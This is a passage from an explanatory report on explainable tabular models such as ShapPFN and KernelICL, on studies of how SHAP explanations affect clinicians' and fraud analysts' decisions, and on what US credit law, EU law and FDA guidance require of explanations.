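| The same small model without built-in explanations | 0.848 |
| ShapPFN without the Shapley penalty | 0.837 |

The model with built-in explanations was no less accurate than the equivalent plain model. But both were much less accurate than TabPFN v2, which newer models have since overtaken, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of these models. Accuracy also depends on how the two errors are weighted. In tuning runs, making the Shapley penalty ten times as heavy lowered the AUC from 0.829 to 0.798.

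On 14 datasets with few features, ShapPFN's values explained 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's and took 0.06 seconds on average to produce, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Without the penalty, they explained 18% of the variation, even though the contributions still added up to the prediction. This is direct evidence that an exact sum does little to show that the individual contributions are right. The two methods also ranked features differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.954. On one dataset the correlation was 0.848, which is low enough to change the reasons in a refusal letter.

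ViaSHAP and ShapPFN remove the long wait for SHAP values and much of the sampling error. The other limits of Shapley values remain, so users still need to interpret the contributions with caution.

### Predictions from weighted past cases

KernelICL, from Miftachov and colleagues, explains predictions by past cases instead of features. It takes the foundation model TabICL and replaces the final layers, which are hard to interpret, with a weighted average of the outcomes in the training rows:

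prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−γ × distance²)

The distance is between the vectors the network computes for the new row and past row i, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For the distance to be meaningful, identical rows must get identical vectors. TabICL normally processes past and new rows differently, so KernelICL runs the past rows through the network a second time as if they were new. The researchers then retrained the model on synthetic tables.

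They tested it on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They used the weights to calculate the effective number of past cases a doctor would have to inspect. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 count as about 2.5 cases.

| Version | Accuracy | Effective share of past cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, average of 32 runs | 83.3% | No case weights |
| TabICL, single run | 83.1% | No case weights |
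| KernelICL with the formula above | 82.9% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, equal vote of the nearest cases, number chosen for each dataset | 82.8% | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, equal vote of the five nearest cases | 81.3% | 0.3% |

The first version of KernelICL is only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than a single run of TabICL. But with a share of 28.6%, a bank with 10,000 past customers would have to look at the equivalent of about 2,900 of them to understand one prediction. A list of five is short enough to read, but it reduces accuracy by 1.8 points. Most of the accuracy loss in this design therefore comes from making the explanation short.

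The prediction is always exactly the weighted vote of the listed cases, which anyone can check. Like the row weights in TabPFN v2, these cases and weights do not show why the network rates those people as similar.

Miftachov and colleagues measured how close each of 154 test patients from a diabetes dataset was, on every feature, to the five neighbours chosen for that patient. KernelICL chose neighbours with much more similar glucose levels and body mass index, both established risk factors, than an ordinary nearest-neighbour method did. It was also right for 75.3% of patients, compared with 68.8% for the ordinary method. The pattern in the neighbours is medically plausible, but it is an average over patients and comes from a separate analysis of a trained network. KernelICL's list of cases is an intrinsic explanation, but a post-hoc one is still needed to show why those cases are similar.

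## What explanations do to the decisions of clinicians and analysts

A hospital that gives up some accuracy for a readable model, or computes SHAP values, usually hopes to improve its doctors' decisions. The doctors should follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance.

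To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who see a model's score and its explanation with people who see only the score. If doctors are right in 70% of cases on their own, 80% with a score, and 80% with a score and a SHAP chart, then the score helped and the chart added nothing. Researchers who compared only the unaided doctors with those who saw the chart would wrongly attribute the ten-point gain to the chart.

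### The Feedzai audit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, published the largest such test of SHAP in April 2026. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, on maternal health, German loans, home-equity credit, incomes and real card payments. A logistic regression or a boosted-tree model produced the scores.

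The reviewers saw the risk score, its rank among all cases and the person's data. In most reviews they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided between "risk" and "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers kept the screen layout the same, randomly varied which of eight SHAP variants a reviewer saw, and included reviews with no explanation as a control.

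The results are odds ratios, adjusted for the difficulty of the case, the dataset and the reviewer's experience:

| How SHAP fills in the unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal, whole background rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
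| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background rows with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. If reviewers without an explanation report strong confidence in 40% of cases, their odds are 0.67. A ratio of 1.58 raises the odds to 1.05, or 51% of cases. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each variant with no explanation. The ratios for clarity compare each variant with the average explanation, because the control group had no explanation to rate. If reviewers found the average explanation clear 70% of the time, ratios of 0.57 and 1.52 would mean 57% and 78%.

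No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The best variant's odds ratio, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, they could be right in 77% to 87% with this variant. The audit therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a useful one.

The conditional, counterfactual and average-value variants clearly raised reviewers' confidence, but the first two were also the least accurately computed. To save time, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values. For most variants, the network named the same top feature as a long run of KernelSHAP in 80% to 90% of cases, but the figure was 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual one. Explanations from these two variants therefore often named the wrong top feature, even by the variant's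 own definition.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a severe risk of automation bias. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because they did not report whether explanations made people more likely to accept wrong scores. Reviewers were much less accurate when the score was far from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). This is consistent with over-reliance, but cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people. Higher confidence could be useful if it rose mainly for correct decisions. The trade site DHInsights describes a study in which physicians given explanations written by a language model became no more accurate but had a better sense of when to be confident.

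The audit also tested whether standard scores for explanations predict how people judge those explanations. A deletion test removes features in order of their SHAP values and measures how quickly the model's prediction becomes uncertain. Sparsity measures how concentrated the attributions are on a few features. Neither better deletion scores nor greater sparsity was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident with sparser explanations. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity, so a bank that chose its SHAP variant by deletion score could pick the one its analysts find most confusing. The sparsity result may partly reflect the display, since every chart had four bars however concentrated the attributions were. Because no variant changed accuracy, the audit cannot show which score, if any, would predict better decisions.

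Only five participants did this kind of work professionally, and for every dataset most participants reported no knowledge of the field. Experienced analysts working on their own cases might use the charts differently.

### Studies with clinicians

Few controlled studies from 2025 or 2026 compare clinicians who see only a tabular model's output with clinicians who also see a SHAP explanation. None appears to have tested an EBM or a scorecard in this way.

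The closest is a study of insulin dosing. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a neural network that recommends doses for hospital patients from their blood tests, glucose readings and earlier injections. They explained it with an extension of SHAP that also covers pairs of features. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds, at least a week apart:

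| What the clinician saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's data | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| The data and the model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| The data, the dose and the explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Error was measured as the distance from a dose agreed by three specialists. Clinicians made significantly smaller errors when shown a dose and an explanation than when shown neither, but the extra gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. The benefit was concentrated among the four junior clinicians. All the clinicians saw the same patients and went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

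He and colleagues then repeated the last round for ten patients, keeping the model's dose but making the explanations faulty by shuffling the contributions among the features. The benefit, measured by a score that combines accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior clinicians. This shows that the clinicians paid attention to the explanations, but not how they would react to a wrong dose with a sensible explanation, which is the more dangerous combination.

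In one study of insulin dosing, the method could make explanations plausible without making them faithful to the network. Specialists reviewed early explanations, and the researchers turned their objections into constraints on the regression that computes the contributions. One patient's lunchtime dose had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the glucose level after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The constrained explanation showed it raising the dose, but the network had not changed. If the network did lower the dose for this reason, the new explanation hides the error. The share of the specialists' chosen features that appeared in the top ten rose from 59% to 81%, which is a gain in plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness.

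Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested attention-based importance scores with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The system also charted the patient's risk over time and added advice from a language model. Confidence rose and perceived workload fell. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, who each judged five patients with the system and five without it. They were right in 72.5% of cases with it and 62.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The three junior clinicians did worse with the system and the five senior ones did better, the reverse of the pattern in the insulin study, though neither change was significant. Because the study compared the system with no AI, its results do not separate the effect of the importance scores from that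 of the risk prediction.

An older experiment by Nagendran and colleagues did separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of its explanation. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* reports that the advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. How much the doctors said the explanation had swayed them did not correlate with its actual influence.

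#### Reliance on wrong advice

For a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska gave clinicians predictions of which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, explained with SHAP or a small decision tree. The clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong predictions.

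*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that tested this more directly. Systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, so the result may not apply to lists of features.

Experience with patients does not reliably correct such errors either. In the second of two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment that did nothing for anyone. Physicians saw which patients recovered, but still gave the treatment more often to the labelled patients and judged it more effective for them.

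#### Ratings

Most other studies only ask clinicians what they think of an explanation. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians gave SHAP charts average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6, but warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP, though one of them said they did not know what a SHAP value is. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same SHAP values through a chatbot and a dashboard. The participants saw advantages in both, but nobody worked without SHAP, so the study could not measure its effect. High ratings are also weak evidence of an effect, because the doctors in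 Nagendran and colleagues' experiment misjudged their own reactions.

### Earlier experiments with a transparent model

An older series of experiments suggests that SHAP's failure to improve decisions is not due to its own flaws, because the experiments found similar results with a simple model whose workings were fully visible. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model had two features for some participants and eight for others. The two versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

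People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following them more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before learning about the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who saw the coefficients had too much to read and overlooked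 the odd layout.

The participants were lay people pricing homes, so the size of the effect may not apply to doctors. But the coefficients were an exact intrinsic explanation of a very simple model, and they still did not help people catch its errors. Making SHAP more faithful may therefore not be enough to improve decisions.

### Deciding a case, debugging a model and auditing a policy

Transparency did help the researchers design these experiments. They looked at the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and so designed the apartment with three bathrooms. They note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. The visible coefficients were therefore useful for finding the model's weaknesses, even though they hindered people who were using the model to price one apartment after another.

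#### Deciding a case

A doctor has to judge within minutes whether one patient's score is wrong. A list of contributions is a poor guide, since a wrong score can come with sensible reasons. The list can still help by showing which facts the model used. If the doctor knows about a recent injury that is not in the table, the score needs adjusting whatever the SHAP values are.

The evidence is better for changing what people see and when they see it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking for the user's own estimate first, warning about unusual cases, and showing the model's workings only on request. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites similar work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think.

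Simplifying an explanation also has risks. When designers showed physicians a few simple rules that approximated a model for adjusting ventilators, the physicians unanimously asked them to leave the rules out. According to *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, the physicians feared that less experienced staff would learn unproven rules and gain a false sense of security.

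#### Debugging a model

Developers are in a much better position to use an explanation. They can spend days on it, compare it with the data and rerun the model to test a suspicion. The explanation only has to point them to something worth checking, so a false alarm takes up some working time but harms no patient. If they find an error, such as the asthma term in the pneumonia model, they can fix it for every future patient, whereas a doctor would have to notice it again in each patient with asthma.

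An obstetrician in Zhu and colleagues' study thought the view showing how a feature relates to risk across many patients would be more useful for "model validation by engineers" than for decisions during a consultation.

A debugging tool should also reveal when an explanation cannot be trusted. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes plotting a patient's SHAP value for a feature beside those of similar patients and fitting a line through the points. If the points lie close to the line, the line roughly describes how the feature affects the prediction. In one example, the points scatter so widely that the card carries a warning not to connect the SHAP plot with the model's behaviour.

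The insulin team's constraints are a mistake for debugging, because a developer needs to see a contribution with the wrong sign and find out whether the network or the explanation method produced it.

The evidence that explanations help developers comes from examples like the asthma term rather than controlled trials, and people are more likely to publish searches that found an error than searches that found nothing. Sensible-looking features can also mislead developers, like those of the TabNet that failed on the breast cancer data. But in the examples, people found specific errors that they could correct, whereas the studies of individual decisions mostly show higher confidence.

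#### Auditing a policy

An auditor asks whether a model's general rule is acceptable, for instance whether it uses race or raises everyone's predicted risk sharply at age 60. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues consider this a good reason to want transparency, even if transparency does not improve individual decisions. With an additive model, the auditor can read every term and confirm that none uses race. SHAP values for a sample of applicants cannot confirm this for a complex model, because they may miss how it treats people outside the sample.

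An auditor who has read the terms still has to measure the model's errors for each group, because a gap between groups can remain even after a developer deletes the terms in question, as in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack model. Measuring errors this way works equally well on a black box.

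## What credit and medical rules ask of an explanation

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires American lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the detailed rules, this requirement discourages discrimination and helps applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives examples of useful reasons, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, or too much existing debt.

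### The duty to give principal reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot just tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds these rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
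- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

Some reasons for refusing credit come from outside the model. If a bank automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the refusal letter must cite the bankruptcy, and no explanation of the model's score would reveal it. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses it, the stated reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

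A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that uses a credit score based on a credit report to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must list the factors in order of their effect on the score. It must also give the reasons for its own decision, so a refused applicant may receive two lists from two different models.

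### One applicant, two main reasons

Suppose a lender gives applicants 4 points for each year in their current job and 3 points for each year of credit history, and approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant with two years in the job and one year of credit history scores 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11 and is refused. The model is transparent, but the formula alone does not show which feature was the main reason for the refusal, because both the job (8 points) and the credit history (3 points) raised the score.

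The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with a reference group's average. The reference group is either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

| Reference group | Average years in job | Average years of credit history | Shortfall for job | Shortfall for credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
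| All applicants | 3 | 3 | 4 points | 6 points |
| Applicants who just passed | 5 | 3.5 | 12 points | 7.5 points |

This person's main weakness is a short credit history when compared with all applicants, but a short time in their job when compared with those who barely passed. Both answers are accurate, and Regulation B allows either.

With two features, the letter would probably name both, but if a model has 20 features and the letter gives four reasons, the choice of comparison group can decide whether a feature appears at all. Applicants who just passed seem the better comparison group for a rejected applicant who wants to know what separated them from approval. A lender should choose one group in advance, because choosing case by case would let it pick whichever reasons are least awkward.

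The average of *all* approved applicants is another reference point, and it differs because it includes people who scored far above the pass mark. The interpretation does not list this method, so a lender who used it would have to show that its results were substantially similar to those of one of the two listed methods.

The applicant can't learn how to get approved from any of these comparisons. They need 19 more points, which would take 4.75 more years in the job or about 6.3 more years of credit history if nothing else changed. But both would increase together, adding 7 points a year, so the applicant would pass after a little under three years.

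### Reasons from additive models, SHAP and attention

Both listed methods assume that each factor has its own score. Scorecards and additive models without pair terms meet this assumption, so a lender can apply the methods to them directly.

With an EBM, the lender still has to make one simple adjustment, which is to subtract the comparison group's average from each term. The terms average zero over the training data, which for loans usually consists of people who got one, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Without the adjustment, choosing the most unfavourable terms compares the applicant with past borrowers rather than with either listed group. Suppose an EBM predicts the log-odds of repayment, and income contributes −0.1 and credit history −0.3 for one applicant. If applicants who just passed average +0.4 for income and −0.1 for credit history, this applicant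 falls short by 0.5 on income and 0.2 on credit history, so income is the main reason even though credit history has the lower term.

Pair terms are less straightforward because the interpretation does not mention them. If a term for income and loan amount together lowers the score, the lender could split its effect between the two or report it as one reason. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would describe that pair accurately.

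An EBM can give a missing income value its own contribution, and that contribution may be the largest shortfall. But if a lender has enough data to evaluate an application and then refuses it, the CFPB does not allow the lender to cite missing information as the reason. An exact explanation of the model can therefore contain a reason that the lender is not allowed to give. The lender could avoid this by asking for the income before scoring the application.

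For boosted trees, lenders need a post-hoc method such as SHAP. For the linear model above, marginal SHAP gives the same shortfalls as negative numbers if the lender uses the chosen reference group as the background data. The values are −4 and −6 with all applicants as the background, and −12 and −7.5 with those who just passed. For a model with interactions, the lender can still compute SHAP values against either group, but it cannot check them against the listed methods, which need scores that the model does not have.

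With a conditional value function, SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model never uses, as it did with x₂ in the earlier lending example. A letter naming that feature would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. A marginal value function avoids this error, but the top reason can still change when the software draws new background rows.

Attention weights are the weakest basis for a letter because they have no sign. If income has the largest weight but raised the applicant's score, naming it as a reason for refusal would be false. Lenders do not have to tell the applicant whether a factor raised or lowered the score, but they have to know this to pick the right factors. The replacement test described earlier could show the direction, but the reasons would then come from that test rather than from the attention weights.

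#### Turning numbers into words

Lenders also have to translate columns into phrases, and this step can change the ranking. Suppose a model has three columns for missed payments, covering the last 3, 6 and 12 months, and an applicant has a shortfall of 3 points on each and 5 points on income. Income ranks first if the lender treats the columns separately. If the lender groups the three columns as "missed payments", their combined shortfall of 9 points ranks above income.

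Grouping features too broadly makes the stated reason vague. CFPB Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024) gives several examples. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender uses profession to predict future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. Under the circular, lenders also may not tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if that reason is inaccurate. A lender with faithful SHAP values can therefore still send an unlawful letter if its software maps each feature to the nearest stock phrase.

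### American credit law in December 2026

The CFPB withdrew Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). Lawyers and software vendors often cite the two circulars as the rules for explaining AI credit decisions. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would review the documents. It also said it would reduce its enforcement to what the law requires, noting that other federal agencies and the states enforce many of the same rules.

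In Circular 2022-03, which dealt most directly with black boxes, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it wrote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

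Withdrawing the circulars did not change lenders' legal duties. The circulars were non-binding, and the requirements they relied on are in the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, none of which contains an exception for complex models. A lender can no longer cite a current CFPB statement about validating SHAP, but it still has to send accurate reasons, and it cannot know they are accurate without some form of validation.

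*CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis last updated on 2 April 2026, lists Circular 2024-07, about credit card rewards, as the only circular still active.

In the trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reported that the CFPB had issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, with much the same content as Circular 2022-03. No official copy appears to exist. The number would normally imply two earlier circulars that year, and the tracker showed neither in April. A new circular would also fit poorly with the CFPB's stated policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies. The article most likely misdated the 2022 circular, although that one came out on 26 May, not 5 May. The report remains unconfirmed, but lenders have the same duty to give accurate reasons either way.

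#### The April 2026 rule

The CFPB changed Regulation B on 22 April 2026, in a rule that took effect on 21 July. The changes cover discrimination by effect, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (CFPB, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, confirms that the section on reasons for refusal is unchanged.

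The rule does affect why a lender might examine a model's explanations. The old regulation included disparate-impact liability, under which a practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without any intent to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice would meet equally well. If a model's use of postcode lowered the scores of Black applicants much more than those of white applicants, the lender therefore had a strong reason to find that effect and look for an alternative.

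Under the new wording, using a neutral feature violates the Act only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. An EBM's curves, or SHAP values for many applicants, can help reveal that postcode works as a proxy, but neither can show what the lender intended.

Lenders still have reasons to run these checks. NCLC notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under some state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The new rule also may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges it in a federal court in Washington. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October.

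American credit law permits both intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. In practice it favours additive models, because the two methods it lists for finding the reasons for a decision were written for them, and a lender can prove that those reasons are accurate. A lender with a black-box model may use SHAP but must show that the reasons it gives are accurate.

### Credit decisions in the European Union

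The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union explained the scope of this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month, after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as too low. She asked how the company had reached that result.

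The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

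Publishing a whole EBM would probably fail this test, because hundreds of lookup tables are no easier for a customer to follow than a formula. A list of SHAP values alone may also fail, because it does not show what a change in the data would do. The most natural way to follow the Court's suggestion is to change the customer's data and rerun the model, which works for any model. In the worked example, the lender could say that 4.75 more years in the job would have been enough. The ruling therefore allows post-hoc explanations if they describe what the company actually did.

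Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not prescribe a type of model or an explanation method. A bank could use an EBM or SHAP to comply, but it would also have to describe what its staff did with the score.

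The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on those rules' definition of a high-risk system, so a delay to the definition could affect it too. Lenders can check the amended Act to see whether the original date still applies.

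### Medical decision support in the United States

American medical law has no equivalent of the refusal letter. But whether a doctor can review software's recommendation helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation. The software must be for health professionals, must support their decisions using medical information about the patient, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. If software fails any of these conditions, the FDA's device rules can apply to it.

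The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how its logic works and how the developers validated it. It does not require an intrinsically interpretable model. A scorecard such as CHADS₂ is easy to review because a doctor can check each factor against the patient's record and recalculate the total. An EBM with 184 terms is exact but much harder to review in a consultation.

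A SHAP chart for a black-box model shows how much each feature moved the score, but not the rule that moved it or the medical evidence for it. The chart alone is therefore a weak basis for independent review. A developer could strengthen it by adding the description of data, logic and validation that the FDA recommends.

Even when a doctor can see a model's whole calculation, it may not provide a sound medical basis for a decision, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. A useful description for reviewers would include how the hospitals had treated the patients in the training data.
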